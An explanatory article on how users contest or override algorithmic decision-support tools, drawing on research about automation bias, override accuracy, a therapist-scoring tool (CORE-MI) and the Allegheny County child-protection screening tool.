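# Letting users challenge and override algorithmic suggestions, and what is lost when users are left out of design

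## What it means to contest or override an algorithm's output

A decision support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a navigation app suggests a route over a bridge, but the driver knows that roadworks have closed the bridge this morning and takes another road. Hospitals, banks, courts and warehouses use similar tools, with more at stake. Researchers in psychology, computer science and law study what happens when the user disagrees with the tool. They also study an earlier stage, when developers either consult future users or build the tool without them. Building a tool together with the people who will use it or feel its effects is called participatory design.

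The driver is an *end user*, someone who receives the output and acts on it, as a nurse does with an alert. A *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, such as a patient or a loan applicant, who may never see the tool. One person can be both. If the driver is a courier and her employer's software docks her pay for leaving the recommended route, she is an end user of the route recommendation and the decision subject of the pay cut.

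### Ignoring, overriding, contesting, appealing

The courier who disagrees can do four things. She ignores the output if she decides without it, even if her route happens to match the app's. She overrides it if she decides against it, and the override is *corrective* if the output was wrong. She contests it if she disputes it with reasons or evidence before someone or something able to change it, for instance by reporting the closed bridge to the map's publisher. She appeals if she asks a reviewer to reconsider a decision already in effect, such as the cut in her pay.

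An override changes the result in one case but leaves the tool as it was, so the next user can get the same bad suggestion. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes intervening from reconfiguring with the example of an office coffee machine. A knob that adds water to a single cup allows an intervention, while a knob that changes the setting for everybody afterwards reconfigures the machine. He ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Refusing an output takes the least, changing the data or the rule behind it takes more, and setting rules for future cases takes more still. In one of his examples, software warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. She can refuse to replace the pump, raise the threshold at which pressure fluctuations trigger a warning, or check whether the raised threshold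 would still have caught past breakdowns. Herrmann derived the ranking from a psychological theory of planning and did not test it on users.

When designers provide no way to override a system temporarily, people override it in cruder ways. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose brake assistant brakes needlessly when cars join the motorway close in front of them. Some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it back on.

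Contesting an algorithm's output demands more of a person than overriding it, because someone else has to accept the reasons. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting from *recourse*. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's judgment and asks what she would have to change, such as paying off another loan. An applicant who contests the decision argues that she would have repaid and that the bank misjudged her. Three kinds of evidence should persuade the bank by its own principles: other equally well-supported models disagree about her, the bank's data about her contain a mistake that changes the result, or a fact outside the model outweighs the facts in it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual software explanations, which describe how an output would change if the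 inputs changed, can expose an error somewhere among similar cases but give too little ground for overturning the decision in dispute.

How much evidence a person needs also depends on what she is asking for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to reverse the decision, and adopts the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. An end user with the power to override can act without first meeting either standard, and any review comes later.

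### Contestability and contestation

In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) distinguish two design problems. Designing for *contestability* means letting expert users explore a system, interact with it and give it feedback, to improve decisions. Designing for *contestation* means giving people subject to a decision the means to appeal it, which may involve no contact with the software.

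Their example comes from Houston, where the school district evaluated teachers with a statistical model of pupils' progress and ended some teachers' contracts based on its results. The company behind the model kept its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations, and won. A better interface for the district's staff would have helped these teachers little, because they needed information and a place to bring a challenge. Lyons and colleagues look to Australian administrative law for a way to handle such challenges. Under that law, a government agency tells people about a decision and how to seek review, and gives its findings, evidence and reasons on request. Review usually starts inside the agency and can continue outside it. Some reviewers can make a new decision, but a court can only order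 the original decision maker to decide again.

An appeals channel can exist but be of little use. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Among the 230 who had appealed the removal of their posts, some found no instructions and others got no reply. Another 245 had not appealed, some because they did not expect an answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, can get a prompt and impartial review, and receives an explanation and a remedy that make sense.

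Not everyone distinguishes "contest" from "override". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its draft principles for AI ethics and found no consensus on what contestability is, beyond the view that it protects individuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* uses the word for information that a decision subject can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Hirsch and colleagues, who proposed contestability as a design principle, had in mind psychotherapists who used software that also assessed their work, so the users were also the decision subjects. A definition wide enough for all these uses is that a system is contestable if it makes disputes about its output possible and gives them effect. A comment box that nobody reads meets only the first condition.

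### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The right to override an algorithm is only as useful as the judgment of the person who holds it, who may reject a good suggestion or accept a bad one.

*Automation bias* means following an output even when available information indicates that it is wrong. The idea emerged from studies of aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an early definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Users make errors of *omission* when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, and errors of *commission* when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation.

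*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with software that gave correct alerts, false alerts or no alert where one was due. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software, which suggests that they had partly stopped looking for errors themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

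*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong judgment of their own. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people excuse a human's mistake more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm, and aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Yet experts are usually the people whom organisations allow to override an algorithm. People sometimes show the opposite tendency, called *algorithm appreciation*, and follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm.

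Training may help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, a target identification task. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could revise their answers. They were less prone to distorted judgment than similar members of the public, but it is unclear whether this was because of their training or because West Point admitted people who were already less prone to it.

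Experimenters often measure something slightly different from these two biases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that many measure *over-reliance*, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, meaning rejection of correct advice. But someone who accepts wrong advice without any sign that it is wrong is unlucky more than biased. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers rather than professionals.

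### When overriding improves accuracy

When a tool gives a yes/no output, whether overrides help depends on three numbers: the tool's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the user overrides (*h*), and the share of its correct outputs that the user overrides (*f*).

The tool is right in a share 1 − *e* of cases, and the user leaves a share 1 − *f* of those alone, which yields (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) correct decisions. The tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The user overrides a share *h* of those, and because there are only two possible answers, each of these overrides lands on the right one. So:

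accuracy with overrides = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *eh*

Without overrides, accuracy is 1 − *e*. The difference between the two is *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*, and it is positive only when

*f*/*h* < *e*/(1 − *e*)

If a tool with a 10% error rate handles 1,000 cases, 900 outputs are right and 100 are wrong. A user who catches half of the errors corrects 50 cases. If she also overrides 5% of the correct outputs, she introduces 45 new errors, and accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.5%. If she overrides 10% of them, she introduces 90, and accuracy falls to 86%. A more accurate tool leaves less room for mistaken overrides. At an error rate of 2%, catching half of the 20 errors corrects 10 cases, so the user improves accuracy only if she overrides fewer than 10 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1%.

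In words, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are corrective. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove the same condition in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and draw out some consequences. A user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so *f*/*h* equals 1, and her overrides lower accuracy on average for any tool that is right more than half the time. If she follows a random 70% of the outputs of a tool that is 70% accurate, her expected accuracy is 58%. Corrective overrides also cannot outnumber the tool's errors, so someone who overrides more than 2*e* of all outputs (a fifth of them, when the error rate is 10%) will do worse than the tool.

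In a small trial, a user who decides at random when to follow a tool can still be more accurate than the tool. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the tool is right in seven of ten cases and the user follows it in seven chosen at random, she has an 18.3% chance of beating it.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated how often people made corrective and wrong overrides in two earlier experiments. In one condition of a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, corrective overrides made up 4.1% of all decisions and wrong overrides 10%, so accuracy fell from 67.4% for the tool alone to 61.5% for the people using it. In the Schoeffer group's own study, the tool was less accurate, at 57.1%. Participants who saw no explanations made corrective overrides in 21.4% of decisions and wrong ones in 19%, which raised accuracy to 59.5%.

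Professionals do better, though not reliably. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected seven clinical studies in which medical staff judged each case alone, then saw a tool's output, then decided. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate *e*, *h* and *f* for each study, along with the break-even value, which is the highest *f* at which overriding would still have helped.

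| Task | *e* | *h* | *f* | Break-even *f* | Tool alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 80% | 77% |
| ECG | 30% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 19% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 80% | 84% |
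| Spinal X-ray | 22% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 73% | 80% |

In all seven studies the staff decided more accurately with the tool than without it, but their overrides improved on the tool's own accuracy in only three. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool makes people less willing to correct it. The knee MRI results fit that explanation poorly, because those radiologists overrode two thirds of the tool's errors, a far higher share than the endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions. The radiologists did worse than the tool alone because they also overrode a fifth of its correct outputs, which the endoscopists rarely did, and this is why the endoscopists' overrides improved accuracy. However, five of the seven tools were simulations, and the two real ones (spinal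 X-ray and colorectal lesions) are both among the three successes.

Users are justified in overriding an algorithm when they know something relevant that it does not take into account. The literature calls these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but has no input for the leg he has just broken. An observer who can see the plaster cast should overrule the formula. But people also see such exceptions where there are none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the role of private information and finds that a person with AI help can outperform both the AI and the unaided person only if the person's information and the AI's overlap little enough. When the overlap is moderate, the benefit exists only for tools of middling quality, because weak tools mislead the person more than they help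 and very strong ones do better without the person.

As *e* falls, *h* may well fall too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. At an error rate of 2%, a user who catches a fifth of the errors instead of half must keep *f* below about 0.4%.

### Costs, goals and responsibility

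The formula gives every error the same weight, but in practice errors are rarely equally serious. Suppose a nurse can only change a "no" to a "yes", by adding patients whom the tool left off a list for a check-up. A correct override catches a patient the tool missed, while a wrong one leads to an unnecessary check-up. If a miss is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary check-up, and *e*, *h* and *f* refer to the "no" outputs alone, her overrides are worthwhile as long as *f*/*h* is below *k* times *e*/(1 − *e*). With *e* at 2%, *h* at 50% and *k* at 10, she can override about 10% of the correct outputs and still do more good than harm. If both kinds of error counted equally, the limit would be about 1%. The value of *k* cannot be derived from statistics. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly argue that whoever sets the probability at which a bank refuses a loan or a school accuses a pupil of cheating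 makes an ethical decision about which mistakes to accept.

The formula also treats the tool's target as given. Herrmann describes a driver who stops a self-parking car because it is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. If the tool's only task is to park without hitting anything, its output was correct and the formula counts her override as a mistake. A high *f* may therefore mean that users are bad at spotting errors, or that they want something the developers never designed the tool to measure, and override counts alone cannot distinguish the two. More accurate predictions would not settle the second kind of disagreement, because it is about what the tool should aim for, and the user may well be right about that.

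In high-stakes work, Schoeffer and colleagues note, the expert can override the tool and ultimately bears responsibility for the decision. It is hard to hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis she had no power to refuse, even if following the tool every time would produce fewer errors overall. Responsibility also affects how people use the power to override. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same outcome. A nurse who accepts a tool's wrong advice not to act can expect milder judgment than one who steps in and turns out to be wrong, so she has a reason to follow the tool regardless of how often it is right.

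## A feedback tool for therapists and the origin of contestability as a design principle

The idea that designers should make algorithms contestable comes from a tool that grades psychotherapists, the Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing (CORE-MI). Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, meant to strengthen a patient's own reasons for change. The therapist asks open questions, reflects back what the patient says, and avoids confrontation and unrequested advice. To judge how well a therapist does this, a trained rater has to listen to a recording and classify each statement. That takes so long that working therapists rarely get feedback. CORE-MI records a session, transcribes it, classifies the statements, and produces a report with scores.

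The tool's developers worked with 1,825 recorded sessions, according to Atkins in *Automated reporting on therapist's fidelity to motivational interviewing*. Human raters had coded 356 of these in detail, and the developers trained the software to predict the raters' codes from what people said and how they said it. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* lists the six measures in the tool's report. Four are ratios or percentages: reflections per question, the share of questions that are open, the share of reflections that are complex (they add something to what the patient said), and the share of the therapist's behaviour that fits the method. The other two rate the whole session for empathy, which is the therapist's effort to understand the patient's point of view, and "spirit", which is how supportive the therapist is.

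Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018) reports that the tool is about 90% accurate compared with a human expert, but does not define a correct evaluation. The 356 coded sessions contained about 300,000 statements, or 840 per session. If the 90% referred to single statements, the software would misclassify about 84 of them in an average session. Some of those errors would cancel out in the totals, but a therapist who read her transcript closely would find many classifications to disagree with.

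### Arguing with a score

*Designing Contestability* (2017) describes the tool, which Hirsch, Merced and colleagues designed. The therapist would see her scores, but her supervisor, clinic manager or an insurer might see them too. Some counsellors objected to being "judged by a machine", and Hirsch and colleagues did not attribute this to a dislike of technology. A manager could harm both therapists and patients by using the scores as a crude measure of staff performance.

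If a human supervisor tells a trainee that her session felt cold, she can ask which moment he means, explain what she was trying to do, and perhaps change his mind. She can't do any of this with a score. The power to override wouldn't help her much either, because even if she ignores the report when she sees her next patient, the score stays in her manager's files.

Some disputes need only a simple correction that anyone can check against the recording. Suppose a therapist says "You're worried about your daughter" and the software transcribes it as "Are you worried about your daughter?", which turns a reflection into a closed question. If the session really contained 11 reflections and 9 questions, 6 of them open, this mistake lowers the ratio of reflections to questions from 1.2 to 1.0 and the share of open questions from 67% to 60%.

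Other disputes require evidence and argument. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a patient who is drunk in the session. Even if the transcript and every label are correct, the therapist can reasonably say that the score reflects the patient's state more than her own skill. This is a "broken leg" case, but here the user is also the person being assessed, and she has an obvious interest in explaining away a bad result. She therefore has to persuade somebody else, such as the manager or insurer who relies on the score. That person was not in the room and may have only the score to go by.

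So a button that lets the therapist correct her own score would not solve the problem. The manager would have little reason to believe a score she could change freely, but if she could not change it at all, she would suffer for the software's mistakes. A contestable system has to give her evidence that a sceptical third party would accept, and that party has to be willing to look at it.

### Four design strategies

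Hirsch and colleagues propose four strategies. The first is to improve accuracy by introducing the tool in phases, starting with expert users in places that encourage feedback. Mistakes do less damage there than in a clinic where the scores already affect pay or promotion, and experts are better able to notice them.

They should also make the system legible, so that a user can make sense of its behaviour. A therapist should be able to open a summary score, see the measures that make it up, and trace each one to the relevant lines of the transcript. This requires no knowledge of machine learning. A therapist who sees that the software has labelled one of her reflections as a closed question can recognise the error, even if she doesn't know what caused it.

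The third strategy is training, including a sandbox where users can try the system without consequences. A therapist might record a practice session full of closed questions to see how far her scores fall. She would learn what the tool responds to and where it fails before she has to dispute a result that matters.

Finally, developers should monitor the system for misuse and for harm that no single case reveals. Users should be able to ask questions and record their disagreement, and developers should look for patterns in what users record. If one therapist in a clinic took all the court-ordered patients, for example, her scores might be low every month. Each score could look defensible alone, but developers who saw the pattern could suspect that the tool was penalising her for her caseload.

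Legibility and accuracy can conflict. A therapist can check a count of open questions line by line, but a good session involves more than open questions. A rating of empathy is closer to what a supervisor cares about, but software may predict it best by combining many features of speech, and then the therapist cannot point to the line of the transcript where the rating went wrong. An accurate but obscure rating may still be worth having as private feedback that the therapist is free to ignore. If an insurer uses the rating to decide on payment, the therapist has a much stronger claim to a measure she can check.

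*Designing Contestability* is a design report with no user evaluation, so it cannot show that the four strategies make disputes easier to raise or to win. Its authors also had a commercial stake in the field. They co-founded Lyssn, a company that sells automated feedback of this kind, and one of them, Atkins, is its chief executive.

### From therapists to other professionals

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, extended the principle to professional work in general. Their main case is predictive coding, software that lawyers use to search for relevant documents during litigation. An earlier version of the paper (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) applied the same argument to software that supports medical decisions. Frameworks for contestable AI that came after *Shaping Our Tools* developed the principle further.

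Older expert systems followed rules that engineers wrote, ideally with the help of experienced practitioners, so a professional who disagreed with a result could look up the rule. Predictive software derives its rules from data. Kluttz and colleagues point out that professionals often cannot inspect these rules and have to guess them from inputs and outputs, and that the rules may change over time.

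Kluttz and colleagues find the usual remedies, transparency and explanation, too weak. Transparency can mean public notice that a system exists, access to its rules, or reasons for a particular result, such as those an American lender has to give a rejected applicant. None of these lets a professional change anything. Explanations also have to leave things out. If a model estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer from 500 features, a useful explanation has to pick out a few of them, and different patients may need different ones. Explanations also give the user information without letting the user add any, although the user may know things the software doesn't have. Kluttz and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether explanations improve decisions.

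They propose that professionals should be able to challenge a prediction inside the system while they work, instead of through a separate appeals process afterwards. At the very least, professionals should see and set the thresholds for the case at hand, so that a default does not decide for them. A lawyer could then choose how likely a document must be to be relevant before the software shows it to her.

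Professionals also have a legal reason to want contestability. Kluttz and colleagues cite a 1981 American appeal ruling about pilots who relied on a badly designed chart that showed information at two different scales. A lower court had found the pilots not negligent, but the appeal court rejected that finding and divided the fault. If professionals can be liable for trusting a bad tool, they need a way to question it before the damage occurs.

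Kluttz and colleagues want professionals' corrections to train the software. This makes users' mistakes more harmful, because a wrong correction can also spoil later cases. The proposal also fits lawyers better than therapists. A lawyer who marks a document as irrelevant is exercising the expertise that the software is supposed to imitate, but a therapist who marks her own session as empathetic is grading herself, and software trained on such corrections might become more flattering. Kluttz and colleagues restate Hirsch and colleagues' strategies as three and leave out training, though they expect users to learn through use. They present contestable design as a research agenda rather than a set of settled techniques.

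### How therapists responded to the scores

The first user evaluation of CORE-MI suggests that training should not have been left out. In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma, Merced and colleagues (2018) asked 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors to hold a mock session, showed them their CORE-MI reports and interviewed them. The novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they considered them objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that did not match their own view of the session. All 21 thought the tool could be useful in feedback and supervision, especially to guide conversations between trainees and supervisors. However, some found the measures hard to interpret, and four worried about misuse at work.

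The paper's title quotes a participant. Northeastern University reports the remark as a sign of how much therapists trusted the software, and in the same article Hirsch urges them to speak up when they disagree with it. The remark fits his worry that they won't speak up at least as well as it shows trust. Trainees are the most likely to use such a tool, and they were the least inclined to argue with it. However, the experienced counsellors may not have been right when they did argue. If the software scores counsellors lower than they expected, it may be wrong or their own estimates may be too generous, and interviews about perceptions cannot show which.

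Much of the later research measured whether users liked the feedback. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, a review, describes a test in which more than 80% of 21 providers found CORE-MI easy to use and intended to adopt it. Lyssn reports that 96% of learners in an evaluation of one of its training tools found the feedback accurate. The 2018 interviews make such figures hard to interpret, because a novice who assumes that a computer is objective will call its feedback accurate whether or not it is. The figures also don't show how often a therapist disputed a score, or whether anyone changed it.

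People rated by such a tool would have real grounds to dispute its ratings. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, a pilot in Kenya from July 2026, compared an AI tool's ratings of 52 school sessions with those of two human raters. On whether a session covered the required contents, the human average was 6.14 and the AI average was 3.23. On skill, the AI average was 6.46, higher than the human average on any of the six dimensions. The large gap on contents suggests that the software and the raters applied different standards, so a session leader who disputed a low rating would probably not find a misheard word to correct. If the standards did differ, correcting the rating of one session would not fix the next.

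LyssnCBT, Lyssn's successor tool for cognitive behavioural therapy, gives therapists and supervisors transcripts and annotation tools alongside the AI's scores, which is roughly what a therapist would need to dispute a score. *AI Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT* describes a randomised trial of the tool with 425 participants. Creed, Salama and colleagues (2022), a group that included people from Lyssn, set out the protocol in *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*. One of the trial's main outcomes is the software's own score for the quality of therapy. If the software undervalues some kind of good therapy, therapists who give it up to raise their scores will seem to have improved.

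*Improving Community-Based Care for Adolescents with ADHD* (Sibley, Bickman, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 23 therapists and 51 adolescents at three community agencies. All the therapists had training and supervision. One group also got a dashboard with digital materials, feedback on whether they had covered the planned content, and AI-generated feedback on their motivational interviewing. *Community Based Care for Minority Adolescents with ADHD*, from the hospital system Seattle Children's, names Lyssn as one of the two technologies involved. Therapists with the dashboard delivered the treatment more efficiently, but the quality of their motivational interviewing declined over time compared with the other group. In focus groups, therapists associated the dashboard with a task-oriented mindset that led them to put efficiency ahead of their relationship with the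 patient.

The trial had few therapists and tested several tools as one package, so it cannot show that the AI scores caused the decline. AI feedback was beneficial in a different setting. In *Can LLM Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2024) randomised 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without AI feedback, and those with feedback improved their reflections and questions. Practice on a simulated patient leaves time to think about a comment, whereas the therapists in the ADHD trial had real appointments to get through and a list of content to cover.

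The developers of the ADHD package involved its future users in the design. *Developing an Implementation Model for ADHD Intervention* describes two pilot studies, focus groups with 32 stakeholders, and a design that displayed feedback with badges and graphs. Even so, therapists who had worked with the finished package brought up the task-oriented mindset in the later trial's focus groups. A button for disputing individual scores would probably not have exposed the problem either, because every score could have been correct while the therapy got worse. Noticing such a decline requires comparing therapists who use the tool with therapists who do not, or at least following the same therapists over time and asking them what has changed.

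## Child protection hotlines: what workers did when they could overrule a risk score

Child protection hotlines offer better evidence on overriding than psychotherapy does, because the agencies that run them record each score, each decision and some of what later happened to the child. The most closely studied hotline is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016 its workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives risk scores to reports of suspected child abuse and neglect.

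### How the Allegheny tool works

When a teacher, doctor or relative phones the hotline, the report becomes a *referral*. Staff then either *screen in* the referral, which sends an investigator to the family, or *screen out* the referral, which ends the matter or leads only to an offer of help. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse. The county may investigate or dismiss the other reports (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), so the tool can affect only those decisions.

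Before 2016, Allegheny County's screeners searched county records by hand and had no standard way to weigh what they found. An analysis from that period, reported in the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, found that staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, contained two statistical models. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years of being screened in, and the other estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years of being screened out. The models used demographic data and records of the family's contact with child welfare, public assistance, the courts and behavioural health services (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The software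 converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral. If one child scored 1 for a repeat report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screener saw a 15.

A foster care score of 18 or more for any child also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, staff could still screen out the referral if a supervisor approved and documented the reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that 29% of the children in discretionary referrals met the threshold for a flag, and that supervisors screened out 21% of those children.

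A screener took the call, searched the records and formed a recommendation before running the tool that calculated the risk score. The screener then passed everything to a supervisor, who made the final decision.

### A glitch that produced wrong scores

For more than a year, the tool often displayed the wrong score. Some database queries returned zero instead of the true count, so a family with three earlier reports could appear to have none. Because the county disclosed the problem, De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how workers responded to wrong scores, which would be unethical to set up as an experiment. They compared the scores workers had seen with scores recalculated later.

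The analysis covered 11,802 referrals in which workers had a real choice. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the display blindly, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. Workers also screened in 66% of all referrals that carried a mandatory flag, but 57% of those that carried one by mistake.

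The tool still influenced decisions. Workers screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, probably because the county has a limited number of investigators. But among referrals whose recalculated score was high enough for a mandatory flag, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%. Workers screened in these referrals at much the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

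According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, screeners were able to make these corrections largely because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the right numbers. Screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The display gave no reasons for a score. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

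### Was the recalculated score right?

The glitch study measures how well decisions agreed with the score the tool should have displayed, not whether they were right about the child. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, cite an internal county report from 2019 that put the tool's AUC, a common measure of predictive accuracy, at 0.72. This means that, given a random child who later entered foster care and a random child who did not, the tool scores the first child higher about 72% of the time. Such a tool can be useful, but nobody should treat its scores as the correct answers.

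*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2022 analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, has the same main title as the three researchers' 2020 study. Its data include 932 referrals that displayed a mandatory flag, only 41 of them by mistake. If workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, as in the 2020 study, they overrode about 300 correct flags and 18 mistaken ones. By the break-even formula, this would be a disastrous record if every correct flag meant that an investigation was the right decision. The case for letting workers override flags therefore depends on a correctly computed flag sometimes being bad advice. For example, a family with a long history may be the subject of a call that alleges nothing harmful.

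De-Arteaga and colleagues examined referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that workers screened in. Investigators opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The county does not share the score with investigators, so they were not just following it. This suggests that workers had good reasons for many of the investigations they added. However, this evidence covers only investigated families, so it cannot show how many children in danger the workers screened out.

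The 2022 analysis also casts doubt on the 57% figure. With only 41 cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the rate may not differ from 66%. The glitch made the displayed score too low in 53% of referrals and too high in 24%, though most errors were small. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried a flag, only 31% did.

Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same recalculated score, accounting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that workers screened in a referral were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Workers did more than correct for the glitch, since that alone would have made the odds equal for the two groups.

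This is probably because the glitch mainly affected families with long histories, since a false zero changes nothing for a family with no records. Some of these families may have been at greater risk than even their recalculated scores implied. Consistent with this, once workers had screened them in, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were 2.8 times as high. The workers used information beyond the display, but it is unclear from the data how much of the difference came from spotting errors and how much from the families' circumstances.

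The evidence on inflated scores is weaker. In the 2020 study, workers mostly treated referrals with inflated scores like others with the same displayed score, except in the highest band, where they screened in fewer of those with inflated scores. The 2022 analysis found that families with inflated scores were no less likely to need services than similar families with correct scores, so following the displayed score may have done little harm.

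Mistaken flags are more worrying because they roughly doubled the odds of a screen-in, and the investigations that followed led to services less often. The increase in screen-ins was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard, given how few cases there were. It may still be a sign of automation bias in the one situation where an override needed special approval. Some screeners may instead have doubted the flag but not wanted to challenge it.

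### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Black families in Allegheny County tend to have more contact with public agencies than white families, and the tool relies heavily on records of such contact. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had let the tool decide alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, it would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children in discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018. The workers, who saw the scores but made their own decisions, screened in 62% and 53%.

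In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data and exclusion rules for its own analyses, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses on it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The number of entries (one per child per referral) fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and many results changed, but the workers' gap remained much smaller than the tool's. Fogliato and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared referrals that involved a Black child with all others and set the tool to screen in the same overall share of referrals as the workers did.

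| Share screened in (Black / white or other) | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 53% / 41% | 62% / 53% | 71% / 51% |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 51% / 43% | 50% / 43% | 68% / 50% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 68% / 59% | 62% / 53% | 66% / 51% |

Random disagreement with the tool would also have narrowed the gap, so a smaller gap does not by itself show good judgment. If workers had ignored race and reversed a random third of the tool's decisions in the original data, they would have screened in 57% of Black children and about 50% of white children, and the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to about 7. A higher screen-in rate for one group is also not necessarily unfair because, as Cheng and colleagues note, children in that group may be at greater risk.

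Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest that workers did not disagree with the tool at random. Most of those interviewed thought that it rated families with long official histories as riskier than they were, and they used the records to understand the current situation instead of counting each entry against the parents. One of the researchers describes an example in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A relative had accused a couple of using cocaine and leaving their one-year-old alone. Someone the county sent to check found a clean house and a mother who had been sober for a year, but the father said he was using drugs again. The worker screening the referral searched the criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The tool rated the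 family as high risk, and in this case the worker agreed and screened in the referral.

Few of the workers said they were trying to reduce racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues found that, among referrals with the same score, workers were more likely to screen in those with a Black child than those without, both before and after the tool arrived.

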